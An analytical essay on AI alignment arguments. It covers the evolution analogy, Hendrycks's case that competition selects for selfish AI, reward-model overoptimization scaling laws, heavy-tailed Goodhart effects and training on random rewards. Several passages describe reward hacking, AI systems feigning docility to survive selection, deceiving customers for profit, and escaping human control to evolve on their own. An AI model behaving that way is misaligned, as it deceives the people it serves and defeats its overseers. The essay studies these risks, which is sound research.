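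These tests would do little to decide between Pope's view and that of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect control to fail when systems become far more capable than people, not when engineers start storing parameters in 8 bits. The forecast also comes from Pope's beliefs about machine learning. Showing that evolution is a bad comparison removes one reason to expect failure without giving any reason to expect success.

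### Whether fitness was the target

Other critics object that evolution never targeted fitness. Selection favours long fur in a cold climate and short fur in a warm one. In some conditions it favours bacteria that make a poison and its antidote, and in others bacteria that save the energy of making them. On this view, selection targets traits, and fitness measures how strongly selection favours them.

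In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist makes a similar point. The cows that give the most milk leave the most calves, so one could say that farmers breed cows for fitness, but everyone says they breed them for milk. By the same standard, evolution selected humans for mating, hunting, gathering, making allies and avoiding disease. Most people do want friends, sex and good health, so evolution looks much more successful when described this way.

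Defenders reply that one can always combine changing pressures into a single target that includes the conditions, such as "grow long fur if it is cold and short fur if it is warm". AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, needed different tactics as its opponents improved, but its reward was always for winning. The critics answer that the bacteria are different, because selection favours a trait at one time and its opposite at another.

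Both descriptions fit everything biologists know about the history of life, so no fossil could show which is right, but the choice between them determines whether humans count as a failure. If the target is whatever traits spread, selection always produces what it selects for, and the claim is as empty as the crudest reading of "survival of the fittest". If the target is maximum fitness in every possible future, almost any animal counts as a failure.

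AI developers can avoid part of this problem because they write down the reward before training starts, but some ambiguity remains. If they reward a trading system according to a share price, its target might be a high share price or a high number from the reward function. Anyone forecasting whether the system will want its target has to choose between these beforehand.

The critics' view does exclude a drive that nothing in training favoured. Critics point out that modern people have much the same drives as their ancestors, which is why readers can still follow the motives in *Gilgamesh*. Defenders accept this but find little reassurance in it. Curiosity and the fear of death are ancient, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only recently. An AI system's drives might likewise stay the same while its actions became unlike anything its developers had seen.

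### Counting people

Some critics accept fitness as the measure and argue that humans have done well by it. There are about eight billion people, and, as Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine*, humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Humans multiplied as they became cleverer, whereas a species might have become so clever that it stopped reproducing and died out. On this view it doesn't matter that some individuals have no children, because evolution works by trial and error across many imperfect individuals, and the species is what succeeds or fails.

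One answer is that people could spread their genes far more than they do. If they cared about fitness above all, men would pay their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. Another is that the success may not last, since birth rates have fallen in many countries and people may one day move their minds into computers that contain no DNA. The critics call this speculation, not evidence, which is fair. But human history so far fits many objectives equally well, including "make copies of DNA molecules" and "make copies of the information in DNA, in any medium". Today's population can't show how well humans would meet each objective once one could be met without the other.

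Our survival is also weak evidence that clever species rarely die out from their cleverness, because of a selection effect: we could not have found ourselves in a species that had already died out. The critics reply that we might have found the remains of other clever species that died out, and we haven't. The absence of remains is some evidence that such extinctions are rare, but it could also mean that clever species hardly ever evolve.

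If this view applies to AI, systems should not do worse on their training objective as they become more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict such a decline during training, so its absence wouldn't count against them. An average over a species may also be the wrong measure of safety, since a single powerful AI system with the wrong aims might do great harm, while a few people who want no children do humanity none.

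### Selective breeding as the better comparison

AI developers choose the training data and rewards, much as breeders choose which animals mate and how they live. For this reason, some critics think dog breeding is a better guide than human evolution to what training produces. Breeders wanted friendly animals and largely got them. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower stress hormone levels than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people without provocation.

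Breeders don't always get what they want, as the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* points out. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. The optimist replies that a careful breeder could have foreseen this. If a hen can come out ahead either by laying more eggs or by bullying the others into laying fewer, choosing the best layer in each coop favours both traits. Choosing the most productive coop would take into account the harm that bullies do.

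The optimist also argues that developers have much finer control than breeders. Breeders have to work with existing variation, and nobody could breed an animal to speak perfect English, whereas developers can supply billions of examples of the exact output they want. The optimist therefore expects a model trained to predict text to do only that, and not to steer towards easily predicted text in order to score better. Researchers could look for such steering.

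The pessimist's forecast is harder to test. He claims sane aliens could predict what chatbots would care about after reinforcement learning, and he lists three things, all untranslatable. His forecast rules out chatbots that really care about being helpful, harmless and honest. But a chatbot that behaves well doesn't refute him, because he says training has optimised it to seem good.

The friendliness of dogs also doesn't show what would happen above human intelligence. A superintelligence with a dog's psychology might love its owners, or it might replace them with owners it liked better. Both sides can agree that training against aggression reduces aggression in similar situations. They disagree about unfamiliar situations and much greater abilities, and dogs provide no observations of either.

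### Whether the comparison predicts anything besides catastrophe

In one online discussion, a critic asked whether the comparison with evolution had ever helped anyone predict anything about AI except disaster. He noted that it doesn't distinguish between Adam and AdamW, two slightly different training algorithms, and that researchers who study the inductive biases of networks don't seem to use it. He saw little reason to trust a comparison on a question that people can't check if it doesn't help with the ones they can. A defender replied with a list of parallels, some with more content than others.

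| Prediction about training | Parallel in biology | Could it have failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection increases what it favours, given variation and inheritance. | The general selection principle | Hardly. It says little more than the principle itself. |
| Models sometimes fit their training data too closely. | Some species suit only one habitat. | Only if this never happened. |
| The best learning rate lies on a single broad peak. | Mutation rates have an intermediate best value. | Partly. A rate of zero teaches nothing and a huge one wrecks the model, so the best rate must lie between them. There could have been several peaks. |
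| Training on a new task erases skills from an old one. | Species lose organs they no longer need. | Yes. A large network might have had room for both skills. |
| Training against hostile inputs makes a model more robust but worse overall. | Resistant bacteria lose out when there is no antibiotic. | Yes. Robustness might have cost nothing. |

The last two have empirical content, but the defender listed them after machine learning researchers had already observed the effects. Any learner's limited capacity would also explain them about as well, so they don't support the evolutionary explanation over this simpler one. The critic added that brains were a better guide, since they had inspired designs such as convolutional networks, which process images.

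One part of the exchange did produce a test. The critic observed that developers usually lower the learning rate during training and that evolution does nothing similar. The defender answered that complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates, so it makes sense to lower the learning rate as a model becomes more complex. He then asked whether lowering the learning rate would still help if the model's complexity stayed the same, which it shouldn't if complexity is the whole explanation.

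Lowering the learning rate can help even when the thing being trained can't become more complex. Suppose a program estimates an average from noisy measurements. It stores only one number, θ, so it can't grow in complexity. After each measurement *x*, it adds η(*x* − θ) to θ, where η is the learning rate. With η fixed at 0.1, the estimate never settles, and its variance stays at η/(2 − η), or about 5%, of the variance of the measurements. If η instead falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, θ is the average of all the measurements so far, and after 1,000 of them its variance is only 0.1% of theirs. Lowering the rate helps here because it averages out noise, so the explanation drawn from evolution is at best incomplete.

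Other defenders claim only that evolution helps people notice how training could go wrong, after which they can reason about training directly. This weaker claim no longer uses human evolution as evidence. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that researchers now have much more direct evidence of how trained systems behave on unfamiliar inputs, and that even poor evidence of this kind is better than the comparison with evolution. That seems right for systems like today's. Applying the direct evidence to systems far more capable than people also requires extrapolation, though from a much closer starting point than human evolution.

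### Competition between AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies natural selection to the population of AI systems that companies and governments build, copy and discard. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether gradient descent resembles evolution. It rests on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin stated in 1970:

- *Variation.* Individuals differ in their traits.
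- *Differential fitness.* Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
- *Heredity.* Parents pass on to their offspring the traits that affect success.

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't mention genes or living things. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies them to AI development, where many developers make systems with different features, competition determines which features become more common, and later systems keep some features of earlier ones. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He thinks we can foresee this without knowing how engineers will build these systems, just as people predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity. But people predicted eclipses using records of earlier ones, and there are no such records for populations of advanced AI.

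Lewontin's conditions also don't determine which traits will spread. Suppose half of all AI assistants always obey the law and half break it when they can get away with it. If customers keep 90% of the law-abiding assistants and 60% of the others, the law-abiding share rises to 60%. If customers do the reverse, it falls to 40%. All three conditions hold in both cases, as long as the assistants' successors inherit their habits.

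Hendrycks therefore needs a reason to expect selfish systems to win. He argues that a system that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught. The second can behave exactly like the first in most situations and break the law when it would gain by doing so. This is a good argument if the system judges the risks well and nobody penalises it for being willing to break the law. Suppose that a system gains 10 from an offence if it goes unnoticed and loses 190 if someone notices. It should expect to gain only when the chance of detection is below 5%. A system that often mistakes 10% for 1% will do worse than one that always obeys. Customers or regulators might also test systems before use and reject any that are willing to cheat.

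Hendrycks describes selfish systems as having no motivation to cooperate with humans. But *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also counts an AI system as behaving selfishly when it helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret, because this reduces human control. A system could do that with no motive of its own, so such behaviour is not evidence of selfish motives.

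### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that this makes selfishness likely. Dog breeding also satisfies them, since dogs vary, they inherit their temperament, and breeders decide which ones reproduce. Yet many breeds have become meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of "natural selection". The conditions cover every kind of selection, but his conclusion depends on what happens under blind selection, where nobody chooses which traits to favour. Hendrycks argues in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that the conditions can hold under either kind, but they think the distinction is crucial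 for predicting which traits will spread.

They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, organisms inherit traits from a few parents, changes are mostly small, and nobody directs the process. AI development differs on each point, because companies borrow ideas from one another, make large changes on purpose and decide which systems to release.

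A defender of Hendrycks can reply that competition may force developers to release systems they wouldn't otherwise choose. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation became safer under strong competition because passengers, regulators and courts punished airlines for accidents. They concede that AI has a much wider range of uses than aviation and that engineers understand its workings less well. But breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history, and their selection still wasn't blind.

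The aggressive hens are a problem for this reply. People controlled which hens reproduced and didn't want bullies, but they bred them anyway, because they selected hens by egg count and bullying raised a hen's count relative to her neighbours. Boudry and Friederich say that domesticated animals are not necessarily safe, and give the example of dogs bred to fight. The hens show that domestication can also produce aggression by accident. If companies choose AI systems by profit, and some systems earn more by deceiving customers, human control over copying won't by itself stop deception from spreading.

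A system that knew how people were selecting it might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich object that a system with a reason to pretend must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it is meant to explain. This objection counts against the claim that selection creates selfishness, but not against the worry that selection might fail to remove selfishness that arose another way. They accept that such cases could be catastrophic and say only that natural selection would not be the cause.

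The two positions rule out different trends. If Hendrycks is right, then in a competitive market without strong rules, systems with firm constraints should not keep gaining ground on systems with weak ones. If Boudry and Friederich are right, selfishness should not build up over successive generations while people control copying and select against it. Researchers could test both claims by giving each year's leading systems the same opportunities to break rules for gain and comparing the results with how widely people used each system. They would have to choose the opportunities in advance, or either side could decide afterwards what counted as selfish.

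Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger to people if they escaped this control, as domestic animals do when they go feral, and evolved without human supervision. If systems copied themselves, varied, and competed over many generations for computing power and money, selection would favour those that preserved themselves and sought dominance. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

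## Overoptimising a reward model: pressure as a measured quantity

Goodhart's law is the slogan that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a related point about British monetary policy in 1975. An example is the hens that breeders chose by egg count, which turned out to be bullies.

The slogan rules out very little, because it leaves open how hard someone has to pursue the target before the measure fails, and how badly it fails. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quantifies both for one kind of measure, the reward models that stand in for human judges in training. To build a reward model, developers usually ask people which response is better in each of many pairs, and train a network to predict the answers. They then optimise a language model to score well on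 it. The network makes mistakes, and the language model can raise its score by exploiting them, which is one form of reward hacking. Overoptimisation begins when further gains in the score make the responses worse by the standard the network imitates.

### An experiment with a gold standard

To detect overoptimisation, researchers need to know how good the responses really are, and asking people at every stage is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label which response was better in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In most runs, the policy was a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers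 optimised it against a proxy and tracked its gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy generates *n* responses to a prompt, and the response with the highest proxy score is kept. The policy's parameters never change. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 responses, which had a gold score of 0.48. It picked an answer about a tornado from 100 responses, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. It picked an answer about a pothole from 30,000 responses, with a higher gold score than the sponge. Scores for a single prompt vary erratically, and the clean trends that Gao and colleagues found appear only in averages over many prompts.

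### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting policy gives response *x* with probability *Q*(*x*) and the optimised policy gives it with probability *P*(*x*), then

KL = Σ *P*(*x*) log[*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)]

with natural logarithms, which make the unit the nat. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. If the starting policy gives two answers equally often and the optimised one always gives the first, it is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

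For best-of-*n*, one can work out the KL divergence without running the model. Let *u* be the proportion of the starting policy's responses that the proxy scores lower than a given response. For a single random response, every value of *u* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the density is 1. The best of *n* responses falls below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*ⁿ, so its density is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. If ties are rare enough to ignore, this gives

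KL = ∫ *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ log(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹) d*u* = log *n* + (*n* − 1) × (average of log *u*)

Under the new density, the average of log *u* is −1/*n*. The result is therefore

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This is 1.84 nats for *n* = 16 and 5.91 nats for *n* = 1,000. Increasing *n* to 60,000 adds only about 4 more nats.

The pressure from best-of-*n* is thus known before anyone looks at its effects. In reinforcement learning, researchers have to measure the KL divergence on the trained policy, so they can't use it to forecast how far the policy will move. They can still use it to forecast the gold score, because a policy that has moved a given distance may have become better or worse.

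### The two curves

Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and wrote *d* for the square root of the KL divergence. The curves below fitted the gold scores well. The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and between proxies. Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero.

| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | *d*(*a* − *bd*) | *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) |
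| Position of the peak | *d* = *a*/(2*b*) | *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) |
| Height of the peak | *a*²/(4*b*) | *b* e^(*a*/*b* − 1) |
| Return to the starting score | At 4 times the peak's KL | At about 7.4 times the peak's KL |

These curves rule out a gold score that keeps rising with the proxy score, one that rises and then levels off, and one that falls and later recovers. They also determine how fast the gold score declines. If the gold score under best-of-*n* peaks at 2.5 nats, for example, the whole gain should be gone by 10 nats, when *n* is about 60,000. This forecast requires no information about *a* and *b* beyond the location of the peak.

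Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, and the curve predicted the gold scores accurately. The evidence for the other curve is weaker, because they chose it after trying several forms on the full data. Its slope is infinite at *d* = 0, so it is probably wrong for very small changes. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

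The decline also refutes a simpler account of what goes wrong. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. The expected gold score then rises steadily with the proxy score, at the rate

Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy score is real, and the gold score never falls. It did fall, so the proxies' errors must be of another kind. Gao and colleagues mainly blamed responses unlike those the proxy had trained on. For instance, a proxy that has learned to score longer answers higher may keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

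A single peak is less remarkable than it looks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that under best-of-*n*, any bounded true reward either moves steadily in one direction or changes direction exactly once as *n* grows. This is too strong as stated. If the true quality of a response at rank *u* is 13*u* − 23*u*² + 12*u*³, the expected quality is 1.83 for one sample, 1.97 for two, 1.88 for ten and 1.97 for a hundred, so it changes direction twice. But the conclusion does hold if average quality rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases. Many proxies could meet that condition, and for all of them best-of-*n* cannot produce a second peak. The close match between the scores and the curve is therefore stronger evidence for Gao and colleagues' formula than the existence of a peak.

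### Whether KL measures pressure in general

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to reach the same gold score, and far more before the gold score began to fall. KL divergence grows roughly as log *n* under best-of-*n*, whereas it grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps under reinforcement learning. So we can't predict the gold score from the fact that a policy is 10 nats from where it started unless we also know which method was used.

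Gao and colleagues concluded that people should not use KL to compare methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to reward. If it began every answer with the same harmless greeting, for example, its KL could rise considerably without changing either score. A small, targeted change can also transform a policy's behaviour while adding little KL. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers measured optimisation by proxy score, although reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak.

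Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to try to stop the policy before it exploits the reward model's mistakes. In this experiment, the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL. Its effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

KL does limit what optimisation can achieve if rewards are well behaved. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They show that a policy with a KL divergence of *K* can't improve the average gold reward by more than *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2, for any positive number *t*. The tightest limit comes from *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, which gives

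gain ≤ σ√(2*K*)

For the best of 16, this ceiling is 1.92 standard deviations, and a perfect proxy would achieve 1.77. The ceiling is proportional to *d*, which also helps explain why the best-of-*n* curve starts out nearly straight.

No such ceiling exists when a proxy score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then achieve an enormous average proxy score at almost no KL while being no better than the starting policy. These policies get their high average from very rare responses with huge errors.

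Suppose the starting policy's scores have a light tail on one proxy, where the chance of a response scoring above *t* is e^(−*t*), and a heavy tail on another, where it is 1/*t*³. An optimised policy could raise the average score by 10 or more in either of the following ways.

| | 1 response in 100 scores above 1,000 | 1 response in 100,000 scores above a million |
|---|---|---|
| KL with the light tail | 9.9 nats | 10.0 nats |
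| KL with the heavy tail | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |

When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve the same gain in proxy reward with less KL divergence by using rarer, more extreme responses. Nearly all its other responses stay the same, so the gold score hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise true value as far as one likes if the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. The prediction comes from an assumption about the proxy's errors, not from the amount of KL divergence.

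Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light ones. They also searched for sequences of words and symbols that one of the models would score unusually highly. Using the best of these in 1% of responses would have required about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03, so the method did not work on that model. These results are only indirect evidence about the errors, because the researchers could see only the scores. They also doubted that real errors are independent of true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which the two are linked so that maximising the proxy minimises true value.

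As a remedy, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, recommend penalising a different distance, Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to responses that have become many times more likely. In the heavy-tailed example, the order-2 Rényi divergence is 11.5 nats for the first policy and 18.4 for the second, so the more extreme policy now receives the larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the proxy score for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards.

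### Later tests of the curves

The rise and fall also appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes models trained on medical questions with rewards from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On a different set of medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The paper plots the scores against training steps, so its results support the shape of the curve but not its formula, which is in terms of KL.

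*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the formula on methods that train a policy directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning curve fitted with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but the best-of-*n* curve, which is a quadratic in *d*, fitted about as well. The results therefore support using *d* rather than KL as the variable, but don't show which of the two curves is correct.

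Gao and colleagues also made a forecast about training in rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If a policy covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, each round contributes (*d*/*k*)[*a* − *b* log(*d*/*k*)], and the total is

*d*(*a* − *b* log *d* + *b* log *k*)

If distances add up and *a* and *b* stay constant, four rounds should thus add 1.39*bd* to the result of a single round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small open models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Overoptimisation shrank but did not disappear, and most versions gained little after the third round. Log *k* implies such diminishing returns, but the reward models became more robust from round to round, which conflicts with constant *a* and *b*. The outcome also depended heavily on whether the researchers kept the preference data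 from earlier rounds, and the formula has no term for that.

The newest fitted law relates the peak gold score to the amount of training data. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons led to better gold scores, but found no clean formula. Aouad and colleagues propose that the peak gold score rises linearly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. They reason that *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* responses, and the best of *m* draws from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 log *m*) standard deviations above average.

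They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak, against 99.0% for log *M*, 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. This is strong evidence against growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*, but it barely distinguishes √(log *M*) from log *M*. When the researchers added noise to the labels, log *M* fitted slightly better for this proxy. With larger proxies and no noise, √(log *M*) fitted better by a statistically significant margin. In all the tests, the researchers selected or reweighted responses the policy had already written, so nobody yet knows whether the law holds when training changes the policy.

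### How far the numbers carry over

Within one family of models, Gao and colleagues found that the constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and that in reinforcement learning *a* could stay the same for all sizes while only *b* changed. Someone who had fitted the constants for a few sizes could therefore predict the peak for another.

Other regularities may not hold when the method changes. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that both peaked at almost the same KL. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, with language models as judges. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130, one with 4 billion around step 320, and smaller ones near the end of the run, at about step 460. Both results could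 be true, because a larger policy might cover more KL per step. But a developer who assumed that the best step to stop at didn't depend on policy size would have trained the largest policy for too long.

A judge's accuracy did not reliably predict the quality of the policy trained against it either. Gao and colleagues had weak evidence that proxies with equal error on test data hold up equally well under optimisation. But in the story experiment, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, while judges that answered at once produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. A partly trained judge with 79.2% accuracy also produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) offers a possible reason, which is that policy quality depends on the proxy's accuracy among the best responses, not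 its overall accuracy.

The result about reasoning depends on the choice of gold model, which answered without reasoning. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare stories from the two kinds of policy, it picked those from policies trained by the quick judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. They also decline to treat their fitted curves as laws.

A developer therefore has to fit the constants again for a new family of models. Gao and colleagues warned that even the form of the curve could break down once models can deliberately manipulate the reward model. A developer who trains on human preferences has no gold model to consult, and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the true reward is unobservable in practice. To find the peak, the developer can pay people to judge responses at several stages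 of training or, more cheaply, run the experiment with a gold model and assume that human approval would peak in the same place.

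## Random rewards that improve a model: telling selection from drift

Genetic drift can spread a trait that gives no advantage, so a biologist who attributes a trait to selection has to show that chance alone probably wouldn't have produced it. Researchers who claim that reward gave a model some behaviour need a similar check, and they can do it by training the model on rewards unrelated to what it did. When one group tried this in 2025, a language model improved at mathematics almost as much as it did with rewards for correct answers.

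### Two definitions of drift

The philosophers John Beatty and Roberta Millstein describe both selection and drift as sampling, since only some organisms in each generation become parents. Sampling is discriminate if physical differences between the organisms affect their chances of becoming parents, and indiscriminate if every organism has the same chance. Millstein defines selection as a discriminate sampling process and drift as an indiscriminate one, whatever the outcome.

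Brandon (2005), in *The Difference Between Selection and Drift*, objects that Millstein's definition puts the dividing line in the wrong place. Suppose an urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and someone draws four, putting each back before drawing the next. If every ball has the same chance, only 37.5% of sets have two of each colour. Now suppose the red paint is slightly sticky, so each draw has a 55% chance of being red. The sampling is now discriminate, but black still outnumbers red in 24% of sets. Millstein's definition counts every one of these sets as selection. Brandon argues that exactly equal chances hardly differ from nearly equal ones, which is why biologists call very small advantages "effectively neutral". Luck is absent only if every organism's chance is either 0 or 1, and he doubts that any real population has been like that.

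Brandon therefore brings the outcome into both definitions. Selection is a difference in reproduction that is due to, and in accord with, a difference in expected success. Drift is any departure from the expected result through sampling error. A single process can then produce both. If a set from the sticky urn contains three red balls, red's share is 75%, which is 25 points above an even split. The expected share is 55%, so selection accounts for 5 of those points and drift for the other 20. Dividing the result this way requires knowing the chances, which takes evidence about fitness other than the outcome.

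Telling selection from drift also requires deciding which circumstances to include in the environment. Beatty imagines a wood where 60% of the trees are dark and 40% are light. By bad luck, dark moths land on light trees unusually often, and birds eat them. The birds discriminate by colour, which suggests selection, yet the dark moths have declined even though the wood favours them. Brandon replies that moths fly around the whole wood, so their fitness depends on its overall mix of trees, and the unlucky landings are drift. If the trees grew in large patches and each moth stayed in one patch, he would treat the patches as separate environments.

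### Warm years and cold years

Brandon thinks such decisions have objectively right answers. The philosophers Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew, known as statisticalists, hold that the division between selection and drift depends on the model a biologist chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy examines an example that Walsh and Ariew later published with Mohan Matthen. One type of organism leaves six offspring in a warm year and four in a cold year, and a second type does the reverse. Warm and cold years are equally likely. If the types start out equally common, a warm year raises the first type's share to 60%, and a cold year then returns it to 50%. This looks like selection because one type leaves more offspring than the other in any given year, but it also looks like drift because neither type has a lasting advantage.

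The Encyclopedia says that the answer depends on the formalism. Type recursions calculate each type's next share from its present share and its fitness, and represent drift as the effect of a limited population size. If a biologist gave both types the same fitness and treated all change as drift, her forecasts would be badly wrong, because in a population of a million this drift would typically change the shares by about 0.05 percentage points a year, whereas the weather changes them by about 10. She therefore has to let the fitnesses vary with the weather, which means calling the change selection.

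The Price equation lets her divide the change between selection and drift in more than one way. One version splits each type's number of offspring into the number she expected and the deviation from it. If she can forecast a warm year, she expects six and four, and all 10 points count as selection. Without a forecast, she expects five of each, and all 10 points count as drift.

Counting the organisms can't show which description is right, because both fit the same numbers. This supports the statisticalists about this example, but the division can still be useful. A biologist's claim has a definite meaning once she states what she took as given when she formed her expectation. The same ambiguity arises in training with random rewards. Someone who doesn't know how a coin will land would attribute its effect on the model to chance, but rerunning the training with the same list of coin tosses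 holds that effect fixed.

### Five parts that can vary separately

A biologist can rarely change one part of evolution and leave the rest alone, but machine learning researchers can do this with reinforcement learning.

| Subprocess | What it determines | How researchers can vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | What the model already tends to do | Start from a different model or an earlier saved version |
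| Sampling | Which responses the grader scores | Train on responses that another model wrote |
| Scoring | Which of those responses earn more | Replace the grader, for example with a coin |
| Updating | How much credit each word of a response gets, and how far its probability moves | Change the formula |
| Chance | Which of the possible runs occurs | Repeat the run with a new random seed |

The claim that reward selected a behaviour is about scoring. A rise in the behaviour during training supports this claim only if the other four parts would not have produced the same rise.

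### Training on coin tosses

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) changed only the scoring in their training set-up. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Alibaba built for mathematics. They trained it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes 16 responses to each problem. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each response by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that response.

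The researchers tried five rules for deciding whether the reward was 1 or 0. They measured the results on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, where the model scored 49.4% before training.

| A response earns the reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer is the one the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
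| its answer matches a particular wrong answer that the untrained model favoured | 24.1 |
| a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it puts any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards for wrong answers may still carry some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and that a response has to be orderly enough to contain a readable answer before it can match anything. Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about the response. If most of the responses the coin rewarded happened to be correct, most of those it penalised were correct too, so this can't explain the improvement.

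The probability of a reward made little difference to the final gain, which was roughly 15 to 20 points whether responses were rewarded at random 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of the time. When no response was rewarded, the model didn't change, because all the advantages were zero.

The researchers then trained eight more models. Two general-purpose Qwen models improved under most of the rules, though less reliably with coin tosses. The OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, changed little unless the rewards were correct. Meta's Llama models gained little from uninformative rewards and sometimes got worse. The main model's gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were newer than all the models. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rules changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The competition has only 30 questions, so the researchers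 warn against reading much into differences of less than about 2 points.

### Code that nobody runs

To explain the gains, Shao and colleagues looked at what Qwen2.5-Math-7B already did before this training. In 65% of its responses, it wrote a Python program and predicted the output, although it could not run code. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. During training with coin-toss rewards, the share of responses with code rose as high as 95.6%.

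If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had both stayed the same, the shift towards code would have raised the overall score by 0.306 × 32.9, or about 10 points, roughly half the gain. The rest must have come from higher accuracy in one or both kinds of response.

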